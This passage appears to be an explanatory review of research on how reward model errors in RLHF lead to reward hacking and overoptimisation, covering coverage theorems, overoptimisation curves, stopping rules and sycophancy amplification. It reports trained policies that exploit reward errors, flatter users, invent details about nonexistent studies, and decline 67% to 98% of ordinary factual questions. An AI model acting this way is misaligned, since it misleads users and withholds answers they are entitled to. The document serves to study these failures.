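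The limit on the average error shrinks as the rarest case becomes less probable. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token answers. Even if the data were spread evenly over them, each would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷, and no test could confirm that the average error is that small.

Developers can instead fix ε in advance and ask which data are safe. Fluri and colleagues prove that D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the states and actions it visits make up less than ε of the data. A learned reward function could give the highest true reward to everything that policy visits and match the true reward everywhere else. No reward would be wrong by more than the full range, so the average error would stay below ε. The bad policy would still be optimal under the learned reward, because it would earn the maximum at every step.

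One example is a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. It can give a harmful answer in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some will hardly ever occur in the data. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no states and actions in common, then no data distribution is safe, because their shares of the data can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one policy has a share of ε or less. With ε = 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. Each must have a high regret averaged over all prompts, though, so a style that does harm only on a few rare prompts might not count.

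For policies trained without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues also find the exact boundary between safe and unsafe data. It is a set of linear constraints, M · D > ε · (range of R*), where the matrix M depends on the true reward, the dynamics and the policies with a regret of at least L. For one choice between three options with true rewards (2, 1, 0) and L = 50%, the constraints reduce to

share of A > 2ε, share of B > 2ε, share of C > ε

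A reward model can make B look as good as A by raising B's reward or lowering A's by 1, half the range, so the data must cover both options well. Making C look best takes a larger error, so C needs less coverage. With ε = 0.1, A and B must each make up more than 20% of the data and C more than 10%. With ε = 0.2, no mixture is safe. M depends on the true reward, so nobody can calculate it for a real task.

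### Penalties and coverage

Fluri and colleagues also study training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They prove that, with full coverage and a small enough error, the trained policy will have less regret than the starting one, provided the starting policy isn't already the best under the penalty. But they prove that for any fixed penalty, the data are unsafe if the worst policy's states and actions are rare enough. For RLHF, which uses comparisons and a KL penalty, the data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect language models to meet this condition, since these models concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

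The KL penalty leaves this gap because the best policy under it multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the harmful answer rises from 0.1% of answers to 13% with a score of 10, and to 96% with a score of 15, although a score of 15 adds only 0.015 to the average error. A rarer answer needs only a somewhat higher score to become common. An answer that starts at one in a thousand needs a score of 11.9 to make up half of all answers, and one that starts at one in a million needs 18.8, which adds just 0.00002 to the average error.

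Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage with a single number. For a policy π and a starting policy π₀ that supplied the data, it is

C = average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the answers y that π gives

A policy that always gives an answer with a starting probability of 0.1% has C = 1,000. The average error on the policy's own answers is at most √(C · mean squared error on the data). In the chatbot example, the mean squared error is 0.001 × 10² = 0.1, so the limit is √(1,000 × 0.1) = 10, which is exactly how much the reward model overrates the harmful answer.

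Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret below a quarter of this square root, where C is now that of the good policy the method is trying to match. A method with a penalty based on the χ² divergence comes within a constant factor of this limit, but one with the KL penalty can fail to, whatever the penalty's weight. Under the χ² penalty, an answer's probability grows only linearly with its score. With a weight of 1, the harmful answer would rise to 0.6% of answers if its score were 10 and to 1.1% if its score were 15. To reach half of all answers, it would have to add about 0.5 to the average error, however rare it was at first. But the χ² penalty also keeps excellent answers rare if they start out rare.

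The coverage a method needs also depends on whether it samples from the policy during training. According to *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), methods that learn only from a fixed dataset, such as DPO, need data that cover every possible policy, while RL needs to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy. This requirement is weaker but not trivial. If the starting policy gives a harmful answer with probability 1 in 1,000, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of only 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000.

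### Whether training would find the error

These theorems concern the worst reward function that fits the data. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri stresses that they do not account for how likely a learner is to end up with that function, and that deep learning often does better than the worst case. The theorems also assume that training finds the best policy for the learned reward.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) drop the second assumption. They study policy gradient, the standard family of RL methods for language models, which raises the probability of answers that score above the current average. An answer's contribution to each update is proportional to its current probability. They prove, for a simplified language model, that errors on sufficiently improbable answers hardly affect training for a given length of time.

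In the chatbot example without a penalty, suppose each answer has its own adjustable parameter. Policy gradient then takes about a thousand times as long to make the harmful answer the more likely one if that answer's starting probability is one in a million rather than one in a thousand. The rarest errors are therefore the easiest to miss in the data but the hardest for training to exploit, so the most dangerous errors are probably those of intermediate rarity. The protection from rarity is also temporary, because Shang and colleagues can guarantee it only for starting probabilities below a threshold that falls exponentially with the length of training.

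They also show that some errors help training. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and is rare, a mediocre one has 0.8 and is more common, and the rest have −1. Training on the true reward can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids this delay.

### What is left with unlimited data

If the data cover every relevant situation, the human model is right, and the learner can represent the true reward, this kind of error vanishes as data accumulate, so the average error goes to zero. The first theorem of Fluri and colleagues implies that the risk of a bad policy then goes to zero too.

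If some situation never occurs in the data, min D is zero and no average error is small enough to guarantee a good policy. A language model gives every answer some probability, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ won't appear in any real dataset.

How a learner fills such gaps depends on its built-in tendencies. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models. They scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a reward model on each family with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found the same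 difference in the original language models' word probabilities, and again when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. Preference data probably contain little about such questions, so the underlying language model strongly influences the answer.

A learner that can't represent the true reward has a lasting error even with full coverage, because the reward it learns depends on which comparisons it gets. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that training changes the policy and so changes which approximation of the reward is best. RLHF may therefore never reach the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons and training.

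### How well accuracy predicts the result

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the others as imperfect copies of it. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 when the policy picked the highest-scoring of several answers, and 0.61 when it was trained with RL. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to policies with quite different regret.

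A small average error does not guarantee a good policy, partly because policy gradient learns from differences in score between answers that the policy actually gives. If a reward model ranks these answers perfectly but scores them almost equally, training hardly changes the policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the lower limit on the time needed for a given improvement grows as the variance of these scores shrinks. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one.

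They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several reward models, using a large reward model in place of human judgement. The table shows three of these reward models, with their scores scaled to be comparable.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on a standard dataset's answers | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 66% | 63% | 0.63 |
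| Trained on the dataset's answers | 59% | 76% | 0.31 |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance, but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The negative correlations are largely due to the third reward model, which the researchers had deliberately compressed. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94, higher than either alone. Variance mainly affects how fast a policy improves, while accuracy affects the level it eventually reaches. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's own answers tended to cause this.

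Later studies also mostly found that accuracy is a weak guide to how good the resulting policy will be. Shang and colleagues trained four language models on 13 reward models each. Ignoring mistakes that their theory classed as harmless usually made accuracy a better predictor of the gain in true reward, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was accurate on a fixed test but gave nearly the same score to all the answers in each group that the researchers inspected. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters varied its scores more and produced a better policy.

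The choice of test also matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. But results fell sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or if the reward model had learned from different prompts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a benchmark of individual users' preferences predicted policy quality much better than other benchmarks did. A test that resembles the intended use is therefore more useful than a general one, but it can't replace evaluating the trained policy.

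### Collecting new data from the current policy

An obvious reply to Fluri and colleagues is that developers can collect more data after the first round of training. In the chatbot example, that round produces a policy that always gives the harmful answer. If people then compare that policy's answers with others, the harmful answer, which made up 0.1% of the original data, will be common in the new data, and the next reward model will score it correctly.

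Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with small language models. In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point ended up with negative true reward, but by the fourth their true reward stayed positive. The most effective approach was to train each reward model on the data from all rounds so far and restart the policy from its original state each time. Policies that continued from an earlier round often couldn't recover from the reward model errors they had learned to exploit. Gains shrank after three rounds, and a small gap between learned and true reward remained after four.

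If new comparisons are too expensive, developers can reweight the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues weight each comparison by how much more likely the current policy is than the starting policy to give both answers. If each answer has become 30 times more likely, the comparison counts 900 times as much. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But a few comparisons can then dominate the fit, and reweighting can't help with answers that nobody compared.

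Sampling new answers also doesn't correct a mismatch in prompts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates mismatches in prompts from mismatches in answers because they have different causes and remedies. If users ask about medicines but the labelled prompts are all about cooking, sampling the current policy's answers to more cooking questions adds no data on questions about medicines.

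Fresh data also cannot correct the evaluators' errors. Wolf and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated its judgements as the truth, so their experiment tested only coverage. In one result from the earlier study of evaluators with limited time, cited in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), RLHF raised performance as judged by the evaluators by 9.4 points, while true performance fell by 1.8. New comparisons from the same people would have favoured the worse policy again.

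## How do reward errors change behaviour as optimisation gets stronger?

Error-regret mismatch concerns the policy at the end of training, but true reward may rise during training before it falls. Suppose the true rewards for A, B and C are (2, 1, 0), the learned rewards are (8, 10, 0), and the policy starts by choosing each option equally often, for an average true reward of 1. The policy first learns to avoid C, which both reward functions rank last, and true reward rises. The policy then shifts from A to B, and true reward falls back to 1. Researchers call this second stage overoptimisation.

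### The measured curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements of every policy would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies for the smaller models' scores, using either RL without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

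Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. These formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
RL: d(α − β log d)

A larger β makes the gain turn into a loss sooner. With best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With RL, it returns to that level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory implied them. However, after they had settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, it predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

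Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true reward peaked at a higher value and at a larger KL divergence. Policy size mattered less, since true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. In a separate test, adding a KL penalty did no more than stopping early would, because true reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty.

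*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The true score also rises and then falls when the reward comes from a model that grades answers against a written checklist, or rubric. In one medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the score that training optimised climbed to 72%. In a science experiment, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

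But true reward doesn't always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for 600 steps with an ordinary KL penalty, again using large reward models as the true reward. Depending on the pair of models, between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in true reward. Yet true reward levelled off, dropping at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty, which limits how far the policy can drift, and the drop was indeed larger in a run with a weaker penalty.

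Some errors, such as a constant added to every score, do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found conditions under which true reward rises steadily, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers as optimisation gets stronger. A theory of overoptimisation therefore has to explain which errors produce each pattern.

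### Why the curve turns

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turn geometrically. As in the proofs about STARC distance, each policy is a point and each reward function is a direction. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and training moves the policy through it in whichever direction raises the learned reward fastest.

Inside the shape, the policy can move exactly in the direction of the learned reward. True reward also rises if the angle between the two reward functions is less than 90°. When the policy reaches a side, it has to move along that side, and true reward may then fall. In the example with three options, the shape is a triangle, and the policy reaches a side when it stops choosing C, whose probability can't go below zero.

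| | A | B | C | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6 | 1 |
| Policy stops choosing C | 44% | 56% | 0% | 9.1 | 1.44 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10 | 1 |

Training with a KL penalty follows a curved path that passes inside this corner, so true reward peaks at about 1.31 instead of 1.44. True reward still falls back to 1 as the penalty weakens.

The geometry also explains why a fall in true reward becomes more likely as training continues. Each turn takes the policy further from the direction of the learned reward, which makes it more likely to move against the true reward. A fall is less likely when the angle between the two reward functions is smaller.

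Karwowski and colleagues tested how often true reward rises and then falls as optimisation gets stronger, using grids, trees and random environments with up to several hundred states. They drew pairs of random reward functions and blended each pair in different proportions to get learned rewards at different distances from the true one. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often the same thing happens with rewards learned from people.

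### A rule for stopping in time

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the learned and true rewards is at most θ. If training moves the policy at an angle φ to the learned reward, the angle to the true reward is at most φ + θ. True reward can't fall while this sum is below 90°, or equivalently, while cos φ > sin θ. The developer can measure cos φ by dividing the learned reward's rate of increase, per unit of distance the policy moves, by the fastest possible rate. Training should stop when cos φ drops below sin θ.

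In the example, θ is about 41°, so sin θ is 0.65. The share is 1 until the policy stops choosing C, and 0.19 from then on. The rule therefore stops training at the corner, where true reward is highest.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point has the highest guaranteed true reward of any point on the training path, provided the learned reward rises more and more slowly along that path. This condition holds when training always takes the steepest route. In their experiments, the stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward.

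On average, this stopping rule also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle would start to fall. Suppose the developer still allows for 41°, but the true rewards are (1, 2, 0), only 19° from the learned ones. Stopping at the corner gives a true reward of 1.56, while continuing would have given 2, so the developer loses 22% of the range. The loss was smaller when θ was small, but the guarantee no longer holds if the developer sets θ too low.

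*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar drawback of caution in language models, where a standard method of training for the worst case reached a lower peak true reward than ordinary RL. The stopping rule has another problem in language models, because it requires knowing how much each update changes the states and actions the policy visits. Estimating this in a large environment can take a lot of computation, and the estimate can be imprecise.

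### Rare, enormous errors

No score in the three-option example is above 10, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors that can be arbitrarily large. It writes the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and shows that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as with a power law. A normally distributed error is light-tailed.

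Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, so that one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before raises its average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.15. A policy that instead gives answers with errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 times gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0024. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 15 points from errors alone would require a divergence of at least 112.

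Kwa and colleagues prove that when the learned reward is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If true reward is light-tailed, a policy that close to the starting policy can't have a much higher true reward. The KL penalty then fails, because it permits an enormous learned reward with no real improvement. The proof doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward.

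Independence between the error and true reward matters for their positive result. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(λ · score), where λ is 1 divided by the penalty's weight and measures optimisation pressure. If the score is the true reward V plus an error X, this factor equals e^(λV) · e^(λX). When X is independent of V, e^(λX) has the same average at every level of V, so true reward improves just as it would without the error. It keeps rising as λ grows, and it rises without limit if V and X are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit. Some of the gain in score still comes from the error. Gao and colleagues show that if V and X are normally distributed with the same spread, only half of the gain is in true reward.

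Real reward models appear to produce light-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly bell-shaped distributions. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. If a policy produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13 and its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points. A stronger search might find worse errors. Developers can also rule out heavy tails by capping the scores, but a cap distorts the goal where extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading.

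With light-tailed, independent errors, Gao and colleagues would not have seen true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on the true reward, and they show that little dependence is needed for true reward to fall. Suppose true reward follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly. For middling answers, with a true reward between −1 and 1, it makes errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. It is therefore unbiased at every level of quality. But the highest scores go to middling answers, because only they can score above their true reward. Among answers that score above 1, the average true reward is about 0.74, but among those that score above 3, it is only about 0.34. As the threshold rises further, the average eventually climbs towards 1, the top of the middling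 range, but never exceeds it, although Kwa and colleagues state that it tends to 0.

### A guarantee from correlation

Developers often trust a reward model because its scores correlate with people's judgements of the starting policy's answers. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out what this correlation guarantees. Let r be the correlation between learned and true reward over the states and actions the starting policy visits, and let σ_H and σ* be their standard deviations there. For any other policy that visits only states and actions the starting policy sometimes visits,

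(gain in true reward)/σ* ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in learned reward)/σ_H − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here χ² is the χ² divergence between what the new policy visits and what the starting policy visits. The proof splits the learned reward into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder can add at most the square-root term to the new policy's score, so any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

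In the three-option example, r is 0.76, the cosine of the 41° angle between the reward functions. For the policy that has just stopped choosing C, the formula guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.27, and the actual gain is 0.44. For the policy that always chooses B, the guaranteed and actual gains are both exactly 0.

The formula suggests penalising χ² divergence in the states and actions visited, and reducing the penalty as r gets closer to 1. RLHF instead penalises KL divergence in the actions alone. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, leaving out the states makes no difference, but over many steps, policies that choose similar actions can reach very different states. In a simulation of diabetes care, the learned reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy's actions but took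 patients' blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared these penalties in five tasks. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, and higher numbers are better.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
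| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than it started. In the traffic task, where the learned reward was average speed, the trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while other cars waited indefinitely on the ramps. The results for the penalties are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report the best of several penalty strengths, judged by true reward. A developer would need some measurement of true reward to make the same choice.

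### Rewards that leave something out

The traffic reward did not account for the drivers who were waiting. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies learned rewards that depend on only some of the things people value. Karwowski and colleagues summarise the paper as proving that optimising such a reward can be arbitrarily bad under certain assumptions.

When resources are limited, stronger optimisation of a flawed reward can first raise the true value and then lower it. Suppose an agent has ten hours to produce a report, and its true value is log(hours of writing) + log(hours of checking), but the learned reward counts only the writing. The agent starts with three hours of each and four hours idle. It first spends the idle hours on writing, which raises the true value from 2.2 to 3.0. After that, more writing means less checking. With 9.9 hours of writing and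 0.1 of checking, the true value is about 0, and it falls without limit as checking time approaches zero.

The learned reward in this example always scores writing correctly. The harm comes from the trade-off between writing and checking, which appears only once the agent has no idle time left, so data from an agent with time to spare would not reveal the problem. Gao and colleagues note that the curves they measured in language models look very similar to those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simple environments.

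### Which traits grow

A developer may want to know about a particular trait, such as flattery, instead of total reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for this from the best policy under a KL penalty. Let g be 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, and let R be the learned reward. Then

change in the share of answers with the trait = Cov(g, e^(λR)) / E[e^(λR)]

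Both the covariance and the average are over answers from the starting policy. The trait becomes more common exactly when answers with it have a higher average weight e^(λR) than answers without it.

Suppose 30% of replies flatter the user, and that flattering replies have a reward of 1 and all others 0. At a pressure of λ = 1, each flattering reply's probability is multiplied by e, or about 2.72, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The new share is

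0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) = 54%

At λ = 3, the multiplier is about 20 and the share is 90%, so a one-point preference is enough to make an occasional habit nearly universal. If only 1% of replies had flattered the user at the start, the share at λ = 1 would be 2.7%, because there would be little flattery to amplify.

Under weak optimisation pressure, the change in the share of flattering replies is roughly λ · Cov(g, R), so only the average rewards of flattering and non-flattering replies matter. Stronger pressure gives more weight to the highest rewards, which can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose 1% of the non-flattering replies are brilliant and have a reward of 3. At λ = 1, the share of flattering replies still grows, from 30% to 49%. At λ = 3, it falls to just under 10%, because most replies are now brilliant ones.

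Best-of-n sampling follows a similar formula, but uses an answer's rank instead of the size of its reward. Suppose 30% of replies are flattering and these always score higher than the rest. The highest-scoring of four replies is then flattering unless none of the four is, so 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76% of the selected replies are flattering.

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average scores back to people's comparisons. If a Bradley–Terry reward fits these comparisons exactly, the gap equals the average log odds that people prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers win 60% of the time, and the other 5%, which endorse something outrageous, win once in 10,000. Agreeing answers then win 57% of comparisons overall, but their average log odds are slightly negative,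 so weak optimisation would make agreement less common.

The researchers tested how often reward models favour flattery, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions, with similar rates for all three reward models. Some of the difference in scores may reflect style, since the instructions that produced agreement may also have produced a warmer tone.

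Next, they split the questions by whether agreement or correction scored higher, and applied best-of-n sampling to a different language model. As n grew, flattery became more common on the questions where agreement scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. That model also flattered users more after RL training.

The formula also gives the smallest fixed penalty that stops flattery from growing. Developers subtract this penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. In the first example, the penalty is 1, equal to the advantage that flattery had. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect such answers during training, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

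### Traits that training left alone

Wang and colleagues' experiment offers a separate check on this idea, because its two reward models gave high scores to different traits. They asked policies about 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist. Before training, the policies invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. The reward model built on the Qwen language model scored invented details above admissions of uncertainty, and the policies trained on it invented details in 97% and 100% of cases. The reward model built on Llama did not score invented details higher, but it gave high scores to replies that made a show of diligence. Policies trained on it invented details in 17% and 30% of cases. But they also did not answer 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

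Neither reward model distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. When a user suggested a wrong answer, replies that accepted it scored about the same as replies that didn't, although the true reward of the accepting replies was 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower. Despite this serious error, training hardly changed how often the policies accepted wrong suggestions, because under the covariance formula an error makes a trait more common only if the learned reward favours that trait. A reward model that neither rewards nor penalises a fault therefore tends to leave it as common as before.

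### Predicting the early part of the curve

The same reasoning applies to true reward itself. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show that for weak pressure the gain in true reward is approximately

A√D + B · D

where D is the KL divergence. A is proportional to the covariance between true and learned reward under the starting policy. B depends on whether answers with extreme scores are better or worse than average, with a correction for lopsided scores. Since √D is Gao's d, this has the same shape as the formula for best-of-n, but A and B come from ratings of the starting policy's answers, before any optimisation.

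Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in datasets of rated summaries, translations and stories, and predicted the gain on the other 70%. Including B made the predictions more accurate than using A alone. But when they trained a language model with DPO, the real gain was only about half the gain in the idealised case at the same KL divergence.

The formula was tested only up to a divergence (D) of 0.1, and it isn't meant to predict the peak. In the three-option example, A is 0.87 and B is −0.33. At D = 0.07, the formula predicts a gain of 0.21, close to the real gain of 0.20. But it puts the peak at D = 1.8, while the real peak is at about D = 0.3 and no policy in this example can go beyond D = 1.1.

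### What each theory has to know

| Theory | What a developer has to know | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | True reward in earlier runs of the same kind | The whole curve for similar runs |
| Karwowski and colleagues | The largest possible angle between the two rewards | When true reward might begin to fall |
| Kwa and colleagues | How common huge errors are, and whether errors depend on true reward | Whether a KL penalty can work |
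| Laidlaw and colleagues | The correlation under the starting policy | A minimum gain for any given policy |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | What the reward omits, and which resources are limited | Whether the eventual loss has a limit |
| Shapira and colleagues | Rewards for the starting policy's answers, and which answers have the trait | How much the trait grows or shrinks |
| Choi and colleagues | People's ratings of a sample of answers | The early part of the curve |

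Only the covariance formula works without any knowledge of the true reward, which is possible because someone has already chosen which trait to look for. It would have predicted the invented studies in Wang and colleagues' experiment only if a developer had thought to check for them.

Several of these predictions also rely on samples from the starting policy, which are least informative about the rare, high-scoring answers that dominate under strong pressure. In the flattery example, 0.7% of replies are brilliant, so a sample of 100 has about an even chance of containing none. A developer whose sample contained none would predict that flattery grows to 90% at λ = 3, when it falls below 10%.

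## Do more preference data remove errors from the reward models of language models?

No experiment can use unlimited comparisons, so researchers can only train reward models on increasing amounts of data and see whether an error shrinks, levels off or grows. An error that has levelled off may still change with more data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with 72 billion parameters on votes from a web forum, and its training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million examples.

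Whether more data removes an error also depends on where the error comes from. Suppose a reward model wrongly favours long answers. If people's choices do too, the error is in the labels (misspecification), and more labels of the same kind won't remove it. If the reward model favours long answers more than people do, the error arose in fitting, and more data may remove it. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare the model's choices with people's on the same answers.

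### More comparisons without human error

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, left people out altogether. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled the answers, and they treated its scores as the true reward. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had each one pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The highest true reward they reached with M comparisons closely followed

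gain in true reward = a + b√(log M)

Under this formula, progress never stops, but further gains soon require far more comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by about 1. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. In the main test, a formula with log M instead of its square root fitted almost as well, and under that formula the same step would take 150 million.

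The researchers also drew noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and a third of these differed from the noiseless labels. The same pattern held, although the fit was slightly worse.

For a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation can gain little and may do harm. The data can therefore support an amount of optimisation that grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

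Because the labelling model's scores defined the truth, these results show how slowly other errors shrink but not what a human bias would do.

### Fifteen million pairs of forum answers

Wang and colleagues used real human judgements from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and counted the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave about 15 million pairs. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each once, and tested the models on labels from other sources.

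| Kind of test | Source of the test labels | Test loss as training data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Flaws that researchers planted in good-looking answers | Fell at every model size |
| Objective | Checks of correctness, for example in maths and code | Fell consistently only for the largest model, and rose on some tests for the 7-billion model |
| Subjective | Choices by Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Soon levelled off or rose at every model size |

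Scores on objective tests improved even though the training labels were votes that nobody had checked for correctness. Popular answers are evidently right often enough for a large model to learn from them.

The flat subjective results are harder to interpret. Some of the remaining loss comes from ordinary disagreement between people. If people split 70–30 on every pair, even a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.61, not far below the 0.69 it would get by giving both answers even odds. But disagreement can't explain a loss that rises. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the test judges use different criteria. As training went on, their models picked shorter answers. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, results kept improving up to about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge is asked only which answer people would prefer, the largest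 model did best after 0.6 million pairs.

They then adjusted the subjective tests for length and formatting. After that, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of them, but more training data still didn't help, and they leave the reason open. A reward model trained on StackExchange votes will at best converge to what StackExchange voters prefer. If Chatbot Arena users prefer something else, more of these votes won't close the gap, and the test can't show which group is closer to the true reward. Chatbot Arena votes are also an imperfect standard, since no single score per model fits them exactly.

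### Length and format

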